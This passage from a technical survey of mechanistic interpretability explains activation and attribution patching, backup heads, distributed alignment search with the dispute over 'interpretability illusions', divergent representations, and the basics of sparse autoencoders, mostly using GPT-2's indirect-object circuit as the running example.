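The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that operate at the second "John". Two duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Two induction heads attend to the word right after the first "John", using information from previous token heads. To test whether these heads supply the position signal, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from prompts where the position signal was different. This produced at least 88% of the fall in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from prompts with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall.

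The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including some backup heads, and covers 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and token position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the heads outside the circuit with average activations, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The circuit does not explain the MLPs, which they left intact.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, and the model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing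 the circuit.

Patching alone would not have established much of this explanation. Nanda patched the whole residual stream at different layers and positions, using a pair of prompts that differed only in the name of the second subject. The relevant information stayed at the second subject until about layers 7 and 8, then moved to the final token. Nanda notes that this is compatible with the model either detecting the repetition at the second subject and moving the result, or moving the name and then looking for the repetition. The experiments on the position signal support the first mechanism, because they show that information about the earlier "John" is present before the move.

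### Estimating many patches at once

Each patch requires another forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster.

A backward pass computes gradients, which measure how quickly the output would change if an activation changed slightly. Write a for a component's activation in the corrupted run, δ for the clean activation minus a, and M for the output measure as a function of the activation. Then

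estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the slope of the metric M at the corrupted activation by the distance to the clean one. The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between the two points. If M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and the distance is 2, so the estimate is 4.

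Nanda compared the estimates from attribution patching with the results of real patches on the John and Mary task. The estimates were close for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. Replacing an entire residual stream is a large change, and a linear estimate is less likely to be accurate for a large change. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to choose which components to test with real patches. For that purpose, missing an important component is worse than selecting an unimportant one, because a real patch will show that the selected component is unimportant.

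Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. For M(a) = a², the second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the corrected estimate is 8. For a real component, H may be too large to compute in full, but one extra backward pass gives the product Hδ, which is all that the formula requires.

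Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the patch.

They measured the improvement by averaging the error over the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the full range of effects. Some of their results are below. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range of years and should choose an end year later than the start year.

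| Model and task | No correction | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41% | 0.62% | not reported |
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested, by between 4% and 92%. It greatly increased the error for Pythia-410M on the John and Mary task, where the patch moved activations too far for a single correction to be accurate. Splitting the patch into K smaller steps reduces the theoretical upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². With five steps, the error fell below its original level, though even five steps helped little on factual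 recall.

This kind of error can change which heads a researcher investigates. When Zhang and Wang patched head 4.11 in GPT-2 directly, it had the seventh largest effect on the John and Mary task. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

They also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, to decide which components need correcting. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is better for deciding what to recheck than what to discard.

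Zhang and Wang treat the result of activation patching as the correct answer throughout, so even a perfect correction would reproduce any mistakes that come from patching one component at a time.

### Patching one input of an OR or AND gate

Two components, A and B, might both feed into a third. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The third component may respond if either input is on, like an OR gate, or only if both are on, like an AND gate.

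| Run | A | B | Output of OR | Output of AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the OR gate, denoising A restores the output from 0 to 1, but noising A does nothing because B is still on. With the AND gate, denoising A does nothing because B is still off, but noising A changes the output from 1 to 0. The same is true of B.

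A single patch always leaves one input on and the other off. In this mixed state, OR gives 1 and AND gives 0. The two tests disagree because denoising compares the mixed state with the corrupted run, whereas noising compares it with the clean run.

The normalised effects therefore cannot be read as each component's share of the total effect. Denoising gives each input of the OR gate an effect of 1, for a total of 2, while noising gives each an effect of 0. Someone who used only noising would conclude that neither input mattered, although together they fully determine the output.

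Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical AND gate in a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines it with "Peace" and raises the score for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising detects the head, the neuron and the encodings of both words. Denoising one component at a time detects only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the earlier steps and is enough to restore the behaviour. A component that restores the whole behaviour may therefore be only the last stage of a longer computation.

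Automated searches can also miss inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search that starts at the output, tests each incoming connection by patching, and then repeats the test on the components behind the connections that matter. Suppose such a search uses noising on an OR gate and tests A first. Corrupting A has no effect, so the search discards A and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting B now changes the output, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

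According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribution patching in the noising direction misses both inputs to an OR gate. When both inputs are on, a small change to either one leaves the gate's output unchanged, so the slope and the estimated effect are both zero.

### Overdetermined effects and backup heads

Philosophers have long discussed the OR case, in which the effect is overdetermined. In an example Mueller takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. If Suzy had not thrown hers, Billy's would still have broken it, and vice versa. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

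Something similar could happen in a network if either of two neurons is enough to push a third close to its maximum. Removing just one of the two would then change the third very little. Mueller points out that if networks are more likely to store some kinds of information redundantly, researchers would miss those kinds more often.

A different problem arises if Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is called preemption, and Wang and colleagues found an example. They expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the right name. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the ordinary name movers even before the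 removal, while the other four behaved in various ways.

The name movers had nevertheless shown large effects under path patching. That method holds the other heads at their original values, so the backups could not respond as they could in the removal experiment. Path patching therefore measured what the name movers normally contribute, while removal measured how much the output depends on having them.

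Wang and colleagues suggested that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate even in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested whether models compensate when a single attention head is removed. The tests included Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. If nothing compensates, the correct token's score should fall by the head's direct contribution. A smaller fall indicates self-repair. This happened for many heads in the later layers, but the repair was incomplete.

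The problem is less severe when the repair is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 from the work on the Hydra effect, which means that if a head normally adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, its backups would add about 0.7 after its removal, and the logit would fall by only about 0.3. A researcher would still detect the head but would underestimate its normal contribution by about 70%. The backups are easier to miss, because they may have little effect until the main head is gone.

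It is less clear how often overdetermination without a backup mechanism occurs in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it there, although redundancy in general is common. Components with similar roles often have additive effects. Each then contributes a measurable share, so patching them one at a time can detect them all.

### Effects that do not carry along a chain

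A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. Mueller illustrates this with another of Hall's examples. A boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

Component A of a network might raise the output by 2 through component B and lower it by 2 through another component. Patching A would then have no overall effect, although A influences the output along both paths. Mueller argues that even if A affects B and B affects the output, researchers should not assume that A affects the output overall unless all the information has to pass through B. The full residual stream can meet this condition, but an individual neuron or head usually will not.

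A circuit search that keeps only components that change the final output may discard the ones that explain how a later component gets its information. For example, Marks and colleagues used latents from sparse autoencoders to study how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. Their circuit included a latent in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it.

Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the activation of this latent instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained latents for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after that, which help explain how the model arrives at the next item. The search also found latents that respond to numbers in citations, perhaps only because the text sample contained many citations. Looking for local effects fills gaps in a circuit,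 but it also adds components that may have little to do with the behaviour.

### Patching in both directions and in combination

Noising and denoising each miss the inputs to a different gate, so a researcher who uses both will detect all four inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing between the directions based on these differences. Mueller goes further and recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if activating it where it is normally inactive produces the behaviour.

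Patching A and B together shows how they combine. Let E(A) be the normalised effect of denoising A alone, and E(A, B) the effect of denoising both. Their interaction is

E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B).

The effect of swapping both components minus the effects of swapping each alone is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the AND gate. If the two components simply add equal amounts to the output, it is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. This is the same as the test for interactions in the factorial designs that Friston and colleagues used to study the brain.

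Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still perform the John and Mary task after they removed any single MLP other than the first, but failed when they removed all of these MLPs together. Single removals alone would have suggested that none of them was needed.

They also used joint removals to test whether their circuit was complete. If it is, removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both with a similar logit difference. The two logit differences stayed close when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap between the circuit and the full model as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit misses some of the ways the full model performs the task or fails at it.

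Testing every combination is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and the whole model has far more. Adding one component at a time requires fewer tests, but it can miss a group whose members have an effect only together.

Chen and colleagues avoid most joint patches by searching for a circuit twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They then sort the connections between components, which they call edges, into three types:

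- AND edges, which only noising detects
- OR edges, which only denoising detects
- ADDER edges, which both detect, and whose effects add up.

They checked this classification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if a single missing input disables the gate. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weak support for the classification, because the OR group cannot include edges that noising detects.

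The roles of the heads provide more independent evidence. In the John and Mary circuit, OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as expected if those heads substitute for each other. AND edges usually came from heads with different roles.

Chen and colleagues compared the combined search with noising alone on three tasks, keeping the number of edges equal. Removing the circuits found by the combined search hurt the model's performance more, which suggests that fewer alternative routes remained. Repeated runs of the combined search also agreed more closely with each other. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the same combination of noising and denoising.

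When run on their own, the combined method's circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the circuits from noising alone, because one input of an OR gate is enough to produce the right output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined method is better. The classification also depends on the two searches keeping similar numbers of edges. If the noising search keeps many more, some edges whose effects add up will appear only in that search, and the method will mislabel them as AND edges.

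## Searching for a subspace to swap, and swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

In GPT-2 small, the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers has only two values, so a single direction in the residual stream might carry it. Patching whole heads cannot identify that direction, because their output also carries the name signal. To swap only the position signal, a researcher first has to find its direction among the infinitely many in a 768-dimensional space.

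Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a researcher's hypothesis about what the network computes. It then uses training to search for directions whose swaps have the effects the hypothesis predicts.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The hypothesis is an algorithm with named intermediate variables. For the John and Mary task, the algorithm might compute whether the repeated name came first, then use the result to choose a name. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory for comparing such an algorithm with a network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

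An interchange intervention tests whether a network implements an algorithm by making the same swap in both. The researcher copies a variable's value from the source run to the base run in the algorithm, patches the matching activation in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a small network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. The network has two hidden neurons,

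H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8. Only p = q = 1 gives a large enough sum, 1.88.

Suppose a researcher thinks that H₁ stores p. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = q = 1. In the algorithm, copying p from the source makes both variables 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, copying H₁ from the source raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, while H₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54 and the answer is "false", so H₁ does not play the role of p.

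Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the two answers agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[net(b, s) = alg(b, s)].

The sum covers N pairs of a base input b and a source input s. Here net(b, s) and alg(b, s) are the answers of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and 1[…] equals 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. The example has 16 possible pairs, and swapping H₁ gives the predicted answer for 15 of them, an IIA of 0.94. But even a swap that did nothing would score 0.75, because most swaps of p leave the correct answer unchanged.

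The network's weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden activations back, the two coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first of these coordinates and then reapplying the 20-degree rotation gives the predicted answer for all 16 pairs. The network represents p and q separately, but each is spread over both neurons.

### Learning the rotation

DAS learns a rotation of this kind by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs, it carries out four steps:

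1. Multiply the base and source activations by a matrix R, which expresses them in rotated coordinates.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source.
3. Multiply by R⁻¹ to undo the rotation, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Adjust R to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. If the swap uses a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

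a′ = a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base) v.

The amount along v now comes from the source, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the base run.

The researcher has to supply the algorithm, the base and source inputs, the layer and token position to search, and the number of coordinates k. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers have proposed candidate algorithms by hand and usually estimate IIA from a sample of inputs because testing every pair is impractical. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation but still requires the researcher to supply the rest.

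DAS also assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variables and that they occupy orthogonal subspaces. Sutter and colleagues have argued that sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps can align a network with any algorithm, so some restriction of this kind is necessary.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is true for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but false for A, B, C, C. For an algorithm that computes w = x and y = z separately and then compares them, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first hidden layer, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60. Another algorithm stores the identity of w and leaves everything else to the last step. It also solves the task perfectly, but DAS never found an alignment for it with an IIA above 0.55, which is close to chance.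 IIA can therefore distinguish algorithms that behave identically. The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the training data and from the best of three runs.

A perfect score does not establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word entails the second. A further rotation trained within this subspace split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace apparently held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same kind of split failed for the equality network, where the score for recovering an object's identity stayed at chance.

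As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. IIA did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The control also shows that a large enough layer can contain directions that steer the output as an algorithm predicts, even without training.

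### An unread coordinate and a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed how a search can find such a direction in a trained network. A simplified version of the argument needs only two coordinates. The first varies with the input but has no effect on later layers. The second can affect later layers, but it is always 0 in normal runs.

Let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation (1, 0), and let the output equal the second coordinate. Copying the whole source activation gives (1, 0), so the output stays at 0. Now patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source has 1/√2 along this direction and the base has −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patched activation is

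(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

and the output changes from 0 to 1.

The first coordinate differs between the two runs, and the second affects the output. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected, because no value of it can change the output, and the second dormant, because it could change the output but does not vary on normal inputs.

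Other mixtures of the two directions produce the same effect, but more weakly. If v makes an angle α with the first coordinate, the swap changes the second coordinate by cos α × sin α times the difference in the first. This product is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals ½. DAS rewards swaps that change the output, so it should favour an even mixture.

Makelov and colleagues argue that MLP layers commonly contain both a disconnected direction and a dormant one. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Information in the residual stream enters the hidden neurons whether or not the MLP does anything useful with it, which supplies a disconnected direction. The output weights can write in practically any direction of the stream, so some pattern of hidden activity will produce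 whatever signal a later head reads. That pattern is dormant if the MLP never normally produces the signal.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal in the John and Mary task by training DAS to find one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and one in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP. Both places come after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had not found that this MLP plays a part in the task.

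The test pairs differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause, and used names and a sentence template that were not in the DAS training data. The researchers measured the fraction of the logit difference lost, 1 − patched/clean. This is 0% if the patch does nothing and above 100% if the patch gives the wrong name the higher logit on average. They also counted how often the patch reversed the sign of the logit difference.

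| What the researchers patched | Logit difference lost | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part of that direction that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
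| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results match the two-coordinate example. Patching one direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, but patching all the hidden neurons, which include that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the output weights ignore also eliminated most of the effect. The MLP's output normally depends only weakly on the order of the names, and the patch made that dependence much stronger.

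Makelov and colleagues then ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, adding the change from each patch to the real MLP's output. The direction they found reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. A random MLP has learned nothing about the task, so the search succeeded because of where the MLP is in the network.

The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, since its three patches had similar effects. Among the attention heads and MLPs in layers 5 to 8, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along this direction for the two name orders. The researchers also calculated a second direction from the name movers' attention scores, without DAS, and patching it also removed more than 100% of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where earlier components cannot bypass the patch, and checking more than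 a direction's effect on the output.

They found a stronger version of the problem in factual recall. For each of 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, they trained a direction in an MLP to change one answer into the other, such as "Paris" into "Rome". The swaps often succeeded, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

This affects attempts to edit facts in a model. Makelov and colleagues proved that each such patch has an equivalent change to the MLP's output weights,

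W′ = W + abᵀ,

where a and b are vectors. Meng and colleagues had used edits of this form to make a model recall a different fact, and Hase and colleagues later found that they work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Dormant directions offer an explanation, because an edit can connect a trace of the subject to a signal for the new answer. Success in editing a layer is then poor evidence that the fact was there.

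### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers who developed DAS responded in Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main measurements, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they reject the conclusion that the MLP direction is an illusion.

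Wu and colleagues, who had seen IIA values around 85% in earlier work with DAS, interpret an IIA of 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also warn that the fraction of the logit difference lost can look large when behaviour has not changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost about half of its preference but still makes the same choice.

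Makelov and colleagues reply in their appendix that four heads write the position signal and three heads read it, so patching a single component may contribute a lot without reversing the answer. Some of Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they ran DAS separately on each attention head in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including heads 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. Those two heads together scored less than 20%. If a component can score 0% and still have a real role in the task, a score of 4% doesn't rule out such a role. A researcher who ranked components by how much patching them reduced the logit difference would probably have added the MLP to the circuit.

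The criticism of the factual recall experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may only return the source's answer and would probably fail on other facts. They also report that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the John and Mary result, because they tested that direction on new names and a new template.

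Wu and colleagues also argue that a correct direction can fail the test of removing the part that doesn't affect the output. Their example is a network with hidden activation (x, 0, x) whose output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the third neuron carries x to the output. That neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, patching the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone raises it only to 1.8, 20% of that change.

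This figure depends on the length of the vector. The formula for patching along a direction assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the patch produce the full change to 5. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the patching formula does not support this. The example does not help Makelov and colleagues either, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test. The output depends on only one direction, so any patch that changes the output will pass. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP's output depends on up to 768 directions.

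The reply's more general objection is that natural activations vary along certain lines or surfaces, and there is no reason these should avoid the directions that later layers ignore. In the three-neuron network, the output ignores the first neuron, yet that neuron always varies together with the third. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the MLP direction as a fact about distributed representations. This is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because it overlaps with an ignored one, but the dormant part is still inactive in normal runs.

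The remaining disagreement is about what a successful swap is evidence for. The successful swap along the MLP direction is evidence that changing this part of the activation can affect the choice of name, but not that GPT-2 uses this direction when it processes the sentence normally, which is what someone tracing a circuit wants to know.

### Activations outside the normal range

In the two-coordinate example, no input produces the patched activation (0, 1). In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent and ask how often they occur and when they matter.

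Swapping coordinates between natural activations can easily produce activations that the network would not produce naturally. Suppose that the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes for which swapping individual coordinates never produces an activation outside the shape.

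Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods: adding the mean difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the patched activations would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. For all three methods, this distance exceeded the baseline distance between sets of natural activations. They stress that this divergence does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

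Divergence is often harmless if it makes no difference to the computation being studied. If W is the next weight matrix, h is the activation and δ is the divergence, then W(h + δ) = Wh whenever Wδ = 0. A divergence can also be harmless over a longer stretch of computation if the final output stays the same. For instance, if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, a swap that changes it from 2 to 5 could create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the behaviour would not change. Grant and colleagues note that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made, since this kind could still mislead someone studying the intermediate steps.

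The harmful cases involve what they call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour after an intervention. Their example has three ReLU neurons that read a vector of four numbers, and the network answers A if any of the neurons is active. Two inputs belong to class A and two to class B:

- A: (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates the first neuron, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the second
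- B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of them.

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both B inputs then produce the answer A. For the first input, the patch activates only the third neuron, which no natural input activates. For the second, it activates the first neuron, which some A inputs also activate. The output alone doesn't show which neuron the patch activated.

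A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a context value that makes C more likely. The first patched input gives A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. At 0.9, none of the natural inputs would produce C. A researcher who tested the patch only at low context values would miss the change from A to C. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their patched activations diverge and test the same patch in several contexts.

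Their proposed remedy is an extra term in the training of DAS. For each swap, they take natural activations that already have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce, and average them to get a vector c. If â is the patched activation, the extra term is

½‖â − c‖² − ½ cos(â, c).

This term is small when the patched activation is close to c and points in a similar direction. Adding it with a small weight to Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

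In a synthetic task with two relevant dimensions, Grant and colleagues trained DAS using only a version of the new term. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 0.999, compared with 0.997 for ordinary DAS. The alignments also worked better on classes outside their training set. Across the trained alignments, those with higher divergence were less accurate on the new classes (R² = 0.73), which is some evidence that reducing divergence is useful in practice.

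Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The average of several natural activations may be unnatural. In their ReLU example, the mean of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three neurons, so the network would not classify it as A. The method also uses the proposed algorithm to decide which natural activations to average. If the algorithm is wrong, the method may draw the swap towards the wrong activations.

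### Changing the target and nothing else

A swap is evidence about a unit only if it changes that unit and nothing else that matters, as Woodward's account of causation requires. Philosophers call an intervention on a cause fat-handed if it also changes other causes of the same effect. For example, giving a patient a pill changes both the patient's blood chemistry and expectation of recovery. In a drug trial, the control group gets a placebo so that both groups have the same expectation.

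Activation patching can also have this problem. A researcher can overwrite one value and leave every other value at that site unchanged, but must first decide what counts as one value. In the two-coordinate example, the patch along (1, 1)/√2 changed the first neuron from −1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1. As a test of the first neuron, this patch is fat-handed, because its effect on the output comes entirely from the second. In rotated coordinates, the same patch is precise, because it changes the value along (1, 1)/√2 and leaves the value along (1, −1)/√2 at −1/√2.

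Whether the swap is fat-handed therefore depends on which coordinates the network uses, and the search was supposed to discover those coordinates. Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that, under certain conditions, one can treat swaps of distributed quantities as ordinary interventions on a new set of variables. This makes the swaps of DAS formally legitimate interventions, but it does not show that the network uses the new variables.

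A perfectly precise swap can mislead as well. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network makes a decision based on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel out and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. Let the base activation be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes the decision to the source's, y = −1, as if h₂ carried the relevant information. Copying h₁ and h₂ together gives (3, 3, 1, 1), and y stays at 1.

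The first swap isolates h₂, as Woodward's account requires, and correctly shows that h₂ can affect the output. The second preserves the normal relation between h₁ and h₂, and correctly shows that the pair makes no difference to the decision in ordinary runs. No swap can both isolate h₂ and preserve that relation, because h₂ never changes without h₁ on natural inputs. A closer minimal pair does not remove the conflict. Two sentences that differ in one word can still produce activations that differ in many coordinates, and copying only some of those coordinates may create a combination that no sentence would produce.

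## Sparse dictionary features as units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Researchers can train one without first proposing an algorithm or choosing a variable to look for, both of which distributed alignment search requires. They treat the dictionary's entries, called latents, as candidate units and use minimal pairs to find the ones that affect a behaviour.

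### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let h be the activation at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8. The encoder converts h into a list z with one number per latent, and the decoder converts z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, and c and b are vectors. The function σ is ReLU or a variant of it, so no entry of z is negative and most are zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of z is that latent's activation strength.

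Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the training loss in this form, apart from an extra term that some versions need:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second term includes S(z), which is larger when more latents are active or when they are more strongly active, and λ sets its weight. A dictionary usually has many more latents than h has entries, so without S(z), h could be rebuilt exactly in countless ways. Choosing the one with the fewest latents makes sense if the model represents only a few things at a time and each adds its own direction to h.

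The original choice for S(z) is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations. Penalizing this sum makes the rebuilt vector slightly too short. For example, if h is exactly a times the direction of one latent, and that direction has length 1, the loss for an activation of z is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2 instead of z = a. Training also has to keep every direction at length 1. Otherwise it could halve the activations and double the lengths of the directions, which would reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector.

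TopK autoencoders avoid the shrinkage by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. This assumes that every input contains the same number of things to represent. BatchTopK relaxes the assumption by applying the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that these rules make different assumptions about the inputs and about how often features occur.

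### Changing one latent and keeping the error

Dictionaries do not rebuild activations perfectly. If the error is e = h − ĥ, a researcher can change the latents from z to z′ and add the same error back:

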